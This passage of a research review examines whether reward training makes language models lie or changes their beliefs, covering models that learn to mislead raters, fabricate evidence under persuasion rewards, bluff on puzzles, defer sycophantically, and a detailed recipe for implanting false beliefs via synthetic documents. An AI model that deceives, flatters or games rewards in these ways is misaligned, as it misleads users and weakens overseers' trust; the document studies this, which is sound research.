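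They found many answers that changed with the passage, but they describe this evidence as anecdotal, and one of their examples is less clear than they suggest. After reading that apples have low potassium, a version of GPT-3.5 trained with the biased judge said that apples are known for high potassium. The second passage said that apples have high potassium, and the question asked whether they have low potassium. The model answered "No", which agreed with the passage, but then added that apples are not a good source of potassium, which contradicted it. Because the model contradicted itself, this example is poor evidence that it was lying consistently.

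The same model answered that bananas are green whether the passage described them as yellow or green. The researchers then asked it indirectly. When asked whether to suggest a banana or an apple to a child who likes to paint fruit and whose favourite colour is yellow, the model chose the apple, which fits a changed belief about the colour of bananas. But when asked which of the two would add a splash of yellow to a still life, it chose the banana, which fits the model having lied about their colour. Models of that generation were often inconsistent on such questions even without biased training, so a single odd choice may be a mistake.

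The banana case matters because the colour of bananas is common knowledge stored in the model's weights, where training could change it. Changing the passage could not show what the model believed, because the model gave the same false answer whatever the passage said. A model whose stored belief has changed will often do this too. The method can therefore identify some lies, but it cannot classify the cases where belief is most likely to have changed.

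The trained GPT-3.5 also repeated false claims when questioned. After it answered that apples are square, the user asked whether it was sure, and it replied that they are definitely square. Its training had not included follow-up questions. Standing by a claim when challenged is one sign of belief depth, but a general tendency to give false answers about fruit would produce the same behavior. The model also withdrew a correct statement that apples are round in response to the same question.

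### A deception probe that found nothing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether a probe could detect misleading answers learned from feedback. They trained one model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. People had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program. In the story task, with a reward model trained on ordinary chatbot users' preferences, approval rose by 9.4 percentage points while correctness fell slightly. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 46.7 to 70.2 percent, and the share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 29.6 to 47.9 percent.

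The probe came from earlier work on a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers had trained to write flawed code whenever a trigger appeared in its instructions. The probe is built from a model's activations when the question "Are you a helpful AI?" is followed by "yes" and by "no". On the sleeper agent, its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random case of bad behaviour above a random case of good behaviour, was 99.3 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Wen and colleagues replaced the probe with a small neural network and searched for the best settings, but on their own model the network did little better than guessing.

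The lie detector may have found nothing because feedback had made the model sincere, or because the model never knew the truth. A later review of the code makes the second explanation more likely in the story task. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training program had cut the stories, which average about 5,000 tokens, to fewer than 500. The shortened versions lacked the information needed to answer in 86 to 88 percent of cases, by GPT-4o's estimate. The reward model received the question, the two possible answers and the argument, but none of the story. When Chandna and colleagues ran the code, the trained models each gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98 percent of the time.

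A model without the full story can only guess and make the guess sound convincing. It isn't hiding an answer it knows, and it hasn't come to believe a falsehood it once rejected. Chandna and colleagues then switched to a newer model, had it reason before answering, and gave both it and the reward model the full stories. Training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent. When they kept the newer model but removed the stories, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They reran only one of the three training set-ups and did not repeat the tests with people, so their result doesn't show that feedback never teaches models to mislead.

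Wen and colleagues replied to the critique in the version posted on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They wrote that popular training software commonly cuts long texts, and that withholding the story from the reward model imitates human raters who have no time to check it. This is a reasonable defence of using a weak rater, but it does not help with the question of belief, which depends on what the language model itself was given.

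The programs are a somewhat better case because the model saw the whole problem in most cases; about a third of the problems were too long for the space the software allowed. But the reward required a program to pass only the two simplest tests. A small model may write a program that passes them and fails on harder inputs without representing it as faulty. Drawing conclusions from a probe that finds nothing therefore requires evidence that the model knew the truth in the first place.

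### Whether the truth direction survives training

Another approach tests whether training changes the internal distinction between true and false that truth probes rely on. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the base version of Llama-3.1-8B with a version trained on example dialogues and with the finished assistant. For each version, they calculated a truth direction by subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. The three directions were very similar.

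A probe trained on the base model also worked on the trained models. On statements about which country a city is in, it classified the assistant's activations with 95.9 percent accuracy, compared with 94.7 percent for a probe trained on the assistant. Across six sets of statements, the two probes' accuracy never differed by more than four percentage points. Adding the base model's direction to the assistant's activations also switched its answers between "true" and "false" about as well as adding the assistant's own direction. The results for a second model family, Mistral, were similar.

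The method can detect change. Du and colleagues ran the same comparison on the direction that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Removing the assistant's refusal direction cut its refusals from 98 to 1 percent, but removing the direction found in the base model left them at 95 percent. Training had thus changed how the model represents refusal while largely preserving how it represents truth. Sturgeon and colleagues found that some other kinds of training shift truth representations broadly.

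However, Du and colleagues tested ordinary facts about cities, inventors and chemical elements, and nobody had rewarded these models for getting such facts wrong. Their result shows that ordinary training preserves the direction that separates true statements from false ones, but not that each statement keeps its position along it. If a model came to believe "this phone supports 5G", that statement would move from the false end to the true end, while the direction itself could stay the same.

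### A probe from before the training

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, measured those positions in models that had learned to make unsupported claims. The reward came from a program instead of human raters, but the program rewarded a claim without checking it, as human raters often do. A Qwen model with 3 billion parameters solved logic puzzles, each with some facts, some rules and a possible conclusion. The model could earn a reward for saying that the conclusion followed, even without a valid proof. To earn a reward for saying that the conclusion did not follow, it had to list everything that did follow, and a checker had to accept the list.

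Before this training, the checker accepted 77 percent of the model's lists. Suppose the reward is 1 for either an accepted list or an unproved "it follows". On a puzzle whose conclusion does not follow, an honest attempt then gets an average reward of 0.77, while the false answer always gets 1. Honesty gets the higher average reward if an accepted list is worth more than about 1.3. When it was worth well below that, training led the model to say "it follows" on at least 80 percent of the puzzles whose conclusion did not follow.

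Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a probe to the model before training, then applied it unchanged to ten models that had collapsed in this way. The probe still ranked the puzzles well, with a 92 to 99 percent chance of scoring a puzzle whose conclusion followed above one whose conclusion did not. But the puzzles whose conclusions did not follow now scored higher than before. At its original cut-off, the probe classified between 55 and 98 percent of them as having conclusions that followed, which was also the answer the models now gave. In models that were honest at the end of training, the same probe and cut-off were right at least 91 percent of the time.

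Both results can hold at once, as an example with invented scores shows. Suppose that before training, the probe gives true conclusions a score of 3 and false ones −3, and classifies anything above 0 as true. After training, true conclusions score 4 and false ones score 1. True conclusions still score higher than false ones, but the probe now classifies both as true.

Bottman and Oblomkov conclude that the model still represents the truth and is bluffing. The ranking supports them, because a model that had lost the distinction between true and false could not separate the two kinds of puzzle. Yet a developer who relied on the old cut-off would have mistaken most of the false answers for sincere ones. It is also unclear whether the model still uses the distinction. Herrmann and Levinstein count something as a belief only if it helps produce the model's output, and a difference that only a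 probe can find may not.

Another possible explanation for the rise in the scores is that the probe may respond partly to the answer the model is about to give. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) explains why the usual way of fitting a probe cannot rule this out. If the model is supposed to answer truthfully in every example, the true answer and the expected answer are always the same, so a probe for either one fits the data. When training later rewards a false answer, the scores can move with the answer even if a separate record of the truth is unchanged.

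In the logic puzzles, the scores cannot depend on the final answer alone, because puzzles that got the same answer scored differently. The scores may reflect both the truth and the answer. The same doubt applies to Du and colleagues, who read the activations just before the model said whether a statement was true or false. They found that the direction can switch the model's answers, but this would be expected whether the direction represents truth or answering "true". Fitting the probe on cases where the truth and the rewarded answer differ would help distinguish the two.

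### Rewards for persuasion

Trivers's theory concerns speakers who gain by changing what a listener believes. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for doing this. Small Qwen models played the prosecutor in cases from the Old Bailey, London's historic criminal court, with a fixed list of evidence for each case. A larger model played the juror and gave its probability of convicting after each of three rounds. The prosecutor's reward was the rise in that probability, plus a small bonus for using the right format.

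When the juror began with a 10 percent probability of convicting, the 4-billion-parameter model raised that probability by an average of 49 percentage points before training and 86 after. Before training, the prosecutor made about one claim per case that the evidence did not support, and after 100 training steps it made more than six. The model also fabricated more in two conversations that were not part of the training, one about selling a house and the other about nutrition.

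Wei and colleagues then tested whether the models recognised these claims as false. They collected fabricated claims from different stages of training and showed them to the version of the model from each stage, along with the case and its evidence. They asked each version whether each claim was an accurate fact about the case. This is better than testing each version only on its own claims, because the claims stay the same while the model changes.

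Later versions of the model were worse at recognising the same fabrications. The fabrications also became more blatant during training, since any given version found the later ones easier to spot than the earlier ones. Even so, the model recognised fewer of its fabrications by the end of training. It made still more mistakes when the judge interrupted the trial to demand a truthful answer than when it was questioned outside the role.

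This experiment gives more support to the idea that training changes belief than any other that rewards winning over an audience. It also weakens an assumption behind the shop experiment, that facts in the instructions are safe from training. The model had the evidence in front of it each time it failed to recognise a false claim, so training seems able to change how a model reads a text even when the text itself stays the same.

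The support is partial because the models still recognised some of their inventions. Wei and colleagues conclude that fabrication came both from deception and from failure to notice that a claim was unsupported. A model would also accept more fabrications if it had merely become readier to answer "true" to any question. Asking about false claims that help the defence would test this. If the model's mistakes increased only for claims that help the prosecution, its beliefs would have moved in the convenient direction, as Trivers's theory predicts for people. If they increased equally for both sides, training would only have made it worse at judging evidence.

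## Experiments in which training moved what a model represents as true

Rewarding a model for persuasion made it worse at recognising its own inventions, but the researchers were not trying to change any particular belief. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did try to do this in *Believe It or Not*. They trained language models on false facts, such as that the standard temperature for baking a cake is 450°F instead of 350°F, then tested how deeply the models believed them. Many of the more plausible falsehoods passed nearly every test. Training can therefore change what a model treats as true. Whether preference training does so depends partly on how closely it resembles the methods that worked.

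### How synthetic document fine-tuning works

The most successful method, synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), gives a model a large amount of text from an imagined world in which the falsehood is true. It has four steps:

1. The researchers write several paragraphs describing that world, including background, supporting evidence and consequences.
2. A language model lists kinds of document that such a world would contain, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. It thinks of ideas for individual documents, writes them, then criticises and revises them. This produces 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, at a cost of roughly $80 per fact.
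3. The researchers put a short tag at the start of each document and add 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without the tag and the web pages, models tended to bring up the false fact in unrelated conversations.
4. They train a finished assistant to predict the next token throughout this text, much as in its initial training.

Nobody scores the model's answers. Slocum and colleagues compared SDF with prompting, which puts a convincing case for the false fact in the model's instructions without changing its weights. They also tried mechanistic editing, which alters selected weights directly, for example to link cakes with 450°F instead of 350°F.

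The researchers used 24 false facts at four levels of plausibility, and usually taught them to Llama 3.3 70B one at a time. A model's knowledge cutoff is the date its training text ends.

| Grade | Example of a false fact | What it contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| After the knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Nothing in the model's training text |
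| Before the knowledge cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports of recent events |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

The researchers had chosen surprising true events, so the original model already found many of the after-cutoff falsehoods plausible. The before-cutoff facts are therefore better evidence that training changed a belief.

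### Whether the model uses the false fact

Slocum and colleagues tested whether a model used a false fact beyond direct questions about it by setting tasks that depended on the fact without mentioning it. They asked the cake model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Another language model judged whether each response fitted the false fact or the true one.

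Models trained with SDF usually relied on the false fact in such tasks, except when it was egregiously false. Some effects extended to distantly related questions. For example, training on the false law of gravity changed a model's estimate of how likely astronomers were to find planets around other stars. Models given false facts in a prompt also applied them widely. Mechanistic editing often changed one consequence of a fact but left related ones unchanged.

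### Whether the belief survives a challenge

The prompted models and those trained with SDF responded differently when challenged. One false fact was that Kansas voters approved a 2022 amendment removing abortion rights from the state constitution, when they had rejected it. The researchers told each model that it had just learned something false and should answer according to what it actually believed. The prompted model gave the correct result, but the SDF model repeated that the amendment had passed by 52 to 48 percent. When another language model disputed this result, the SDF model defended it with details from its training documents, such as high turnout in rural counties.

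Slocum and colleagues tried four ways of making the reasoning model Qwen3-32B reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, and none consistently weakened the false beliefs. The model changed its position in at most 10 percent of its reasoning traces. In one trace, it noted that 350°F was common advice but still settled on 450°F. The researchers suggest that models may not have learned to question their own beliefs while reasoning, so later training could change this result.

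SDF might also have taught the models to keep up a pretence. To check, the researchers told a model without SDF training to pretend that a false fact was true, then put it and the SDF model in situations where a false answer would do real harm. On the subtle and before-cutoff facts, the pretending model gave the false answer much less often than the SDF model.

SDF models often gave up a false fact after an apparent web search returned the true account. But the original model gave up true facts about as readily when a search returned the false account, so this does not show that the SDF models had known the truth all along.

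### What truth probes found

Slocum and colleagues trained a truth probe on a model's internal representations of general knowledge, then applied it to pairs of statements about each false fact, one true and one false. They counted a success only when the probe classified the false statement as true and the true one as false. SDF succeeded for most of the false facts, but not the egregious ones.

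Prompting also did well on this test, even though prompted models abandoned their claims when challenged. A standard truth probe can therefore respond to what a model has just read in its instructions, so a high score is weak evidence of a lasting belief.

In a stricter test, the researchers looked for any consistent difference between implanted falsehoods and genuine knowledge. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller Llama model. For comparison, they included 20 facts that they had not implanted. For each of the 60 facts, they trained a probe on the other 59 and tested it on that one. Because some implanted facts were true, the probe could not succeed just by recognising material from synthetic documents. It still identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but it missed all the after-cutoff ones and three of the five before-cutoff ones.

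The model did not necessarily disbelieve the falsehoods that the probe caught. The researchers found that the probe was using features linked to hypothetical situations and to how normal a text seemed. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, so the probe may have responded to their tone.

### Why plausible falsehoods took hold

The best predictor of success was the probability the model gave the false answer before training, which explained about 60 percent of the variation between facts on most measures. This is likely because an inverse cube law conflicts with much of what a model has learned about orbits, tides and spacecraft, while one golfer's decision conflicts with only a few news reports. The result agrees with the prediction that training least changes the beliefs that many other tasks depend on, although this training did not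 use rewards.

Training a model on an egregiously false claim could lead it to treat the claim as true in some contexts and false in others. The model trained on an inverse cube law of gravity used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when the researchers asked it to criticise a text that stated it. If they had asked only physics questions, the model would have seemed to believe the law firmly.

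The amount and variety of training text also mattered. Models usually began to adopt plausible falsehoods after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, while adding more documents continued to strengthen egregious ones. For one egregious falsehood, repeating 2,000 documents instead of using 40,000 different ones lowered the share of false answers to open questions from 80 to 50 percent.

When the researchers replaced the varied documents with paraphrases of the original description, models answered direct questions about as well but used the fact much less in related reasoning. Preference training that rewards one kind of sales reply may repeat a claim thousands of times in nearly the same setting. This would resemble the paraphrases more than the varied documents, so it might teach the model the answer without creating a deep belief. Rewarding the same claim in many different conversations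 would be more likely to change the belief.

### Training on conversations

Training on conversations, the format used in preference training, can change a model's beliefs. Slocum and colleagues also generated chats in which an assistant stated the false facts. When they trained a model to predict both the user's and the assistant's words, it adopted the false facts as strongly as it did when trained on documents. Training only on the assistant's words, which is the usual practice, worked less well. The researchers also trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models on chats, because they could not train those models on plain documents, and these models strongly adopted the false facts.

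An instruction to pretend did prevent a change of belief. In one version, every training chat began by telling the model that a set of facts was false but that it must act as if they were true. When the researchers removed this instruction for testing, the model did not believe any of the facts. A warning was much less effective. Documents that began with a warning that they were fake and meant to make a model believe something false still changed the model's beliefs, except about the egregious facts.

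The researchers suggest that the instruction to pretend directs the changes into the part of the model used for role-play and away from the part used for truthful answers. If that is right, the instructions given to a shop assistant during training could affect what it comes to believe. An assistant told to play a salesman who will say anything might learn the false claims as part of the role, while one that earns approval for the same claims under ordinary instructions has no such role to attach them to.

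### The same false answer with and without belief

An instruction can affect the training answers even if it is removed before training. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) chose 12 recent events for which Qwen3.6-27B strongly favoured the true outcome. They had the model answer questions about each event under two sets of instructions. One told it to assert a false outcome and never admit that it was false. The other described a world in which the false outcome had happened, with its consequences, and told the model that it knew this to be true. They then deleted the instructions and trained separate copies of the model on the two sets of questions and answers.

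All the trained copies stated the false outcome. To find out whether they still represented the true one, the researchers applied a truth probe and calculated a margin:

M = (T − F) / s

Here T is the average probe score for statements of the true outcome, F is the average for statements of the false one, and s is the standard deviation of scores on unrelated prompts. If T is 2, F is −1 and s is 1.5, the margin is 2, and the model still clearly represents the true outcome, rather than the false one, as true. If training changed T to 1 and F to 2.5, the margin would be −1, and the model would represent the false outcome as true instead.

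Most copies trained on answers from the coherent story had a negative margin. Copies trained on answers from the bare instruction to assert the falsehood generally kept more of the true belief, although they told users the same thing. Two sets of conversations can therefore teach the same false claim but affect belief differently. Rewarding the shop assistant for a detailed, consistent account of why a phone supports 5G may change its belief more than rewarding a bare "yes".

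The more a copy still represented the true outcome as true while asserting a false one, the more often it also gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Across the 12 facts, the correlation was 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on another. For 11 of the 12, the copy trained on the coherent story gave fewer of these answers. If preference training works in the same way, an assistant that lies to please customers may also misbehave elsewhere, which would give developers a chance to notice. They might not get that warning if the assistant has come to believe what it tells customers.

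### Models trained to play historical people

Role-play can also separate what a model says from what it believes. Sturgeon and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B to speak as 15 historical characters, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and a generic Victorian spiritualist. For each character, they wrote 120 false claims the character would have believed, such as that an invisible ether carries light, and 120 false claims on similar topics that the character would have rejected. A model that takes on Darwin's beliefs should come to treat the ether as real without becoming more likely to accept the false claims Darwin would have rejected.

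Models fine-tuned on 300 in-character answers identified themselves as the character 98 percent of the time, but their truth scores for the character's false beliefs rose by only 0.05 on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one. When a user objected, the models defended 65 percent of the true claims the character would have believed, but only 14 percent of the false ones. They often retracted a false claim while staying in character.

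Sturgeon and colleagues also used a more intensive method, Open Character Training. It works like this:

1. The researchers write a short "constitution" describing the character's voice and view of the world.
2. Another language model answers questions in the way the constitution describes.
3. Direct preference optimization trains the first model to favour those answers over its own out-of-character ones.
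4. The researchers fine-tune the model on descriptions of itself that it writes as the character.

The table compares how models behaved after these two kinds of training. It also includes a model trained on bad medical advice.

| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | False claims tested | Defended when challenged | Used in related reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-character answers | The character's false beliefs | 14.2% | 34.5% |
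| Character training | The character's false beliefs | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Bad medical advice | Claims in 13 categories, from atrocities to capital cities | 56% | 82% |

After character training, the models defended only 13.5 percent of the falsehoods that their character would have rejected. They also denied modern facts unknown in the character's time 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did. However, the researchers tested both kinds of character model with the character's instructions in place, so the higher rates may partly reflect better acting.

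### Why the researchers retrained the probes

Because training can rotate the truth direction, Sturgeon and colleagues fitted a new probe to each trained model. In one late layer, in-character fine-tuning had turned the direction by about 35 degrees on average, the bad medical advice by about 55 and character training by about 66. The researchers also rescaled each probe's scores:

c = (s − f) / (t − f)

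Here s is the score of the statement under test, f is the average score of known false statements, and t is the average score of known true ones. This makes scores from different models comparable even if one probe produces larger numbers than another.

For character training, the researchers report a change of 0.124 in a middle layer, which is not directly comparable with the 0.05 for in-character fine-tuning. The 0.05 is the rise in the scores of the character's false beliefs, while the 0.124 is how much more those scores rose than the scores of falsehoods the character would have rejected. When the researchers applied this second measure to both methods in the same late layer, character training scored 0.201 and in-character fine-tuning −0.029. By this measure, only character training moved the model towards representing the character's false beliefs as true.

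The size of the movement is uncertain. The estimate of 0.201 fell to 0.04 when the researchers applied the original probe with its original scale, and rose to 0.39 when they kept the original direction but rescaled the scores for the trained model. All the estimates are positive, but the largest is nearly ten times the smallest. The researchers also removed the direction that separates what a character would endorse from what the character would reject, and 61 percent of the effect remained, so it is unlikely that the probe was responding only to how well a claim suited the character.

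### Beliefs that moved without direct training

Narrow harmful training can make a model misbehave on subjects the training didn't cover, an effect called emergent misalignment. After training on bad medical advice, Sturgeon and colleagues' Llama model gave misaligned answers to 6 percent of open-ended questions, up from none. Its truth scores rose by 0.28 for claims that denied historical atrocities or praised the people responsible, but by only about 0.01 for ordinary factual falsehoods.

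A smaller Qwen model showed the same pattern after training on insecure code. Its score for denials of atrocities rose by 0.23, compared with 0.41 for a version trained on bad medical advice. The code contained no claims about history, so training can change what a model represents as true about a subject without including any claims about it.

The researchers trained one model to play the mathematician Ada Lovelace and another on bad medical advice, using the same number of examples for each. When challenged, the Lovelace model defended 3 percent of its false claims and the medical model 46 percent, so the amount of training does not explain the difference. The researchers suggest that role-play selects a character the model already contains, whereas harmful training partly reshapes its view of the world.

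Training a model to tell pleasing falsehoods might therefore change its beliefs indirectly. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found that training a model to assert what it represents as false can make it misaligned. In Sturgeon and colleagues' experiments, misaligned models represented some unrelated falsehoods as closer to true. An assistant that began by lying about phones might therefore end up with false beliefs about something else. Neither study followed one model through both changes, so this remains a guess.

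### When behaviour and probes disagree

The model trained on bad medical advice defended false claims at high rates in every category, including simple ones about capital cities, where its truth scores had hardly changed. Across the 13 categories, how often the model defended claims was not reliably related to how much their truth scores had changed, and how often it reasoned from them was not related at all. The challenge test therefore seems to have measured a general tendency to stand by earlier statements. But that tendency cannot fully explain the results, because the model defended ordinary truths only 35 percent of the time.

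In the models trained on in-character answers, a claim's truth score agreed somewhat better with whether the model defended it. These models defended about 7 percent of claims with truth scores one standard deviation below average and about 27 percent of those one standard deviation above. The relationship is weak, but it appeared in 14 of the 15 characters.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found a different conflict when they trained models on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport. The models wrote wrong answers to new questions, and the truth probe became worse at telling those answers from correct ones as the training answers became more wrong. But when offered a choice of answers, the models still gave the correct one a higher probability. Although the probe results alone might suggest that the models had lost much of their knowledge, the answer probabilities suggest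 that they could still tell correct answers from wrong ones when shown both.

### How close these methods come to preference training

Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) can change what a model believes, but it does so by training the model on text that another model wrote. Reinforcement learning strengthens answers the model already produces, which tends to disturb existing knowledge less. SDF's success is therefore only weak evidence that rewarding a model for approval would change the same beliefs.

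The experiments in *Knowingly Wrong* come closer, because the models learned from answers they had written themselves. But those models learned by imitating every answer in the training set, not by comparing a pleasing answer with an unwelcome one, and Villegas-Suarez and colleagues say they have not tested direct preference optimization.

Character training does include such a comparison, which makes it the nearest of these cases to preference training. The match is imperfect because the better answers were chosen according to a constitution, and nobody rated how pleasing they were. The larger problem is that Sturgeon and colleagues measured belief only after the model had also learned from its own self-descriptions, so either stage could have changed its beliefs. Testing the model between the stages, and testing another copy trained only on the self-descriptions, would show how much the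 preference step contributed.

Beliefs about how to behave may also respond differently from beliefs about cakes or elections. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) used synthetic documents to teach a model a belief about reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. It added a test to those of Slocum and colleagues by asking the model to judge examples of the conduct that later training would reward. The documents did not prevent the model from becoming misaligned when it learned to exploit such flaws. Asking an AI shop assistant to judge its own sales replies, presented as someone else's, would similarly test whether it had come to believe them.

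The closest experiment that used only rewards remains Bottman and Oblomkov's. Their models were rewarded for unproved claims but kept an internal distinction between true and false conclusions. They also cite a 2026 study by Nabi, which found that reinforcement learning rotated a probe's direction, but a refitted probe was as accurate as before. Both results suggest that rewards can change how a model represents the truth without erasing that representation. But the logic puzzles, like the shop's product table, gave the model the facts it needed. A belief stored only in the weights might be easier to change, especially if the model treated the false claim as plausible before training.

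## Whether a model that agrees with a user has changed its answer or is pretending

The training experiments above changed a model's weights, so the new beliefs lasted. A model can also drop a correct answer during a conversation, without any change to its weights. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and adds, "I think it's Sydney." A model that answers "Canberra" when the user offers no opinion may answer "Sydney" here.

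One explanation is that the model defers to please the user. It still treats Canberra as the answer, so what it says differs from what it believes. Pandey (2026) defends a version of this view in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*. The other explanation is that the model gives too much weight to the user's word as evidence. Its answer has then really changed, at least for that conversation, and there is no gap between belief and assertion to detect. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue for this view in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* In-context updating means that a model revises its answer in response to information in the conversation, which is often useful, for instance when a user corrects an outdated fact.

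*Complacent, Not Sycophantic* (2026) objects to the word "sycophancy" because a sycophant flatters people to gain an advantage, and a language model has no interests. The two explanations can be compared without resolving this objection, because they differ on whether the model still represents its original answer.

Training might also change how a model weighs evidence without changing any particular belief. If raters reward agreement, the model may learn to give users' claims more weight. It would still answer "Canberra" when asked neutrally for Australia's capital, so comparing its neutral answers before and after training would not reveal the change.

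### How much a user's word is worth

Some switching is reasonable. Suppose a model faces a question with four options and gives its own answer a probability of 0.80 and the user's answer 0.05. The odds in favour of its own answer are 16 to 1. Bayes' rule says how far the user's claim should move them:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance that the user would name this option if it were correct, divided by the chance that they would name it if the model's answer were correct. If the user is right 60 percent of the time and spreads their mistakes evenly over the three wrong options, the ratio is 0.60 / (0.40/3) = 4.5. The user's answer needs a ratio of 16 to become as likely as the model's own, so the model should become less confident but keep its answer.

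| How often the speaker is right | Likelihood ratio | Model's own answer | Speaker's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (guessing) | 1 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| 60% | 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| 84% | 16 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 90% | 27 | 0.35 | 0.59 |

A model that switches to the user's answer is giving the claim too much weight if the user is right 60 percent of the time, but it is reasoning well if the user is right 90 percent of the time, even if the user is wrong in this case. Real mistakes also cluster on the most tempting wrong option. If half of the 60-percent user's mistakes fell on this option, the user would be only 3 times as likely to choose it when it is right as when it is wrong.

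Shapira and colleagues also use Bayes' rule as a standard for judging an update. They do not assume that models apply the rule, and earlier research found that models often depart from it.

### Claims from users, experts and tools

If a model agrees only to please, its answers should depend more on who is speaking than on how reliable the speaker is. Shapira and colleagues tested this on Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6 called Terra and Luna, using multiple-choice questions that each model had answered correctly. They added a sentence endorsing the wrong option that another model found most plausible, and varied who endorsed it.

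All four models sometimes adopted the wrong answer, whoever endorsed it. They followed experts, textbooks and the results of a lookup tool far more often than they followed the user. When the sentence gave a source's past accuracy as 20, 50 or 90 percent, the models followed that source more often the higher the figure was. But they gave somewhat more weight to a bare opinion from the user than to one from an unnamed friend.

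A user who quotes a professor may want the model to agree with the professor, so a model that agrees could still be trying to please the user. To test this, the researchers had the user and another source back different wrong answers in the same message. When the models changed their answer, they sided with the more trustworthy source more often than with the user, which is hard to explain if they were trying to please the user.

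A low rate of agreement can be misleading, as a comparison of two of the models shows. On half of the questions, the model had first answered wrongly and the added sentence gave the correct answer. Opus 5 adopted the suggestion 21 percent of the time when it came from the user and 27 percent when it came from a credible source, so it hardly distinguished between the two. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 78 and 98 percent. Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic, but it was also much less likely to accept a good correction.

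Opus 5 may simply be more confident in its first answers. But the same link appeared when the researchers kept the model fixed and tried to reduce its sycophancy. Their instructions warned only about deferring to the user, but also made the models less responsive to credible sources. Across frontier models and interventions, the reductions in sycophancy and in responsiveness to credible sources had a correlation of 0.87.

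### An answer that the user will never see

People who flatter an employer often say something else in private. Shapira and colleagues looked for a similar difference in the four models. In one condition, they told the model that the user would see its answer and might respond. In the other, they told it that only an independent grader would see the answer and that the user could never find it out. In both, they told the model that it would be scored only on correctness.

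The user's wrong claim shifted the models' answers by about the same amount in both conditions. A model that ignored the instructions would also give this result, so the researchers checked that the models had understood them. They asked the models who would receive the answer. They also had the models choose between RELAY, which earned points only if the user received the response, and SAFE, which earned a fixed number regardless. The models could use information about the audience when it affected their points.

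This is good evidence that the model does not deliberately flatter the user when the user is watching, but it does not rule out a trained habit of pleasing. If replies that agree with "I believe the answer is B" are highly rewarded thousands of times in training, the model may learn to agree whenever that sentence appears, without representing an audience. The private condition still included that sentence, so the habit would still operate.

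The test has two other weaknesses. In both conditions the models were told that only correctness counted, so they had little reason to please the user even when the user was watching. A model can also answer questions about a private grader correctly without treating the grader as real. A sharp fall in agreement in private would have been strong evidence of pretending, but the absence of a fall is weaker evidence that the answer has changed. Private estimates were better evidence in the experiments on people, because participants could lose money by giving a false one.

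A better way to detect a habit of pleasing is to have the user express a wish instead of a belief. "I'd be pleased if you said B" gives no evidence that B is correct. Shapira and colleagues tested such sentences on two small open models. Llama-3.1-8B gave way to a wish in 57.7 percent of cases, almost exactly as often as to an opinion. Qwen2.5-7B gave way to a wish in 73.6 percent of cases and to an opinion in about 51 percent. Giving too much weight to evidence cannot easily explain these results. Small models may treat "Please let it be B" as an instruction, or respond to any mention of an option, but either would be closer to obeying the user than to learning from them. The researchers do not report this comparison for the four frontier models.

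### Removing the weights that support agreement

The small models also allowed a direct test of whether sycophancy and useful updating depend on the same parts of a network. Shapira and colleagues did the following:

1. They collected 512 examples in which the model gave in to a user's unsupported claim or doubt.
2. For each weight, they estimated how much less likely those answers would become if the weight were zero.
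3. They protected the weights that mattered most for ordinary questions and instructions.
4. They set the 1,000 highest-scoring remaining weights to zero, out of several billion.

After the researchers zeroed the 1,000 weights they had chosen, Llama gave in to the user on 37.5 percent of new questions, down from 57.4 percent. Its scores on general tests hardly changed, and zeroing 1,000 random weights of similar size had almost no effect. But the pruned model also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources, although the researchers had used no such cases to choose the weights. When they chose 1,000 weights again using only claims from reliable sources, about a third matched the original set. Repeating the original selection with different examples gave an overlap of 70 to 85 percent, so giving in to users and accepting reliable corrections depend on only some of the same weights.

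The size of the shifts supports the charge that models over-weight users' claims. Before pruning, a user's wrong claim raised the natural logarithm of Llama's odds for that answer by an average of 5.59, which multiplies the odds by about 270. That increase would be justified only if a user choosing among four options were right about 99 percent of the time. A reliable source's wrong claim raised the logarithm by 6.49, so Llama gave a user's unsupported opinion almost as much weight as a reliable source.

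In Llama, pruning reduced the effect of the user's wrong claims by about a third and the effect of a reliable source's correct claims by more than half. In Qwen, it reduced the user's influence more than the source's. Depending on the model, removing sycophancy this way can therefore reduce useful updating more than harmful agreement. Pruning had no consistent effect on excessive praise or on validating a user's moral views, so an explanation of factual agreement may not explain flattery.

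### When the user's opinion enters the computation

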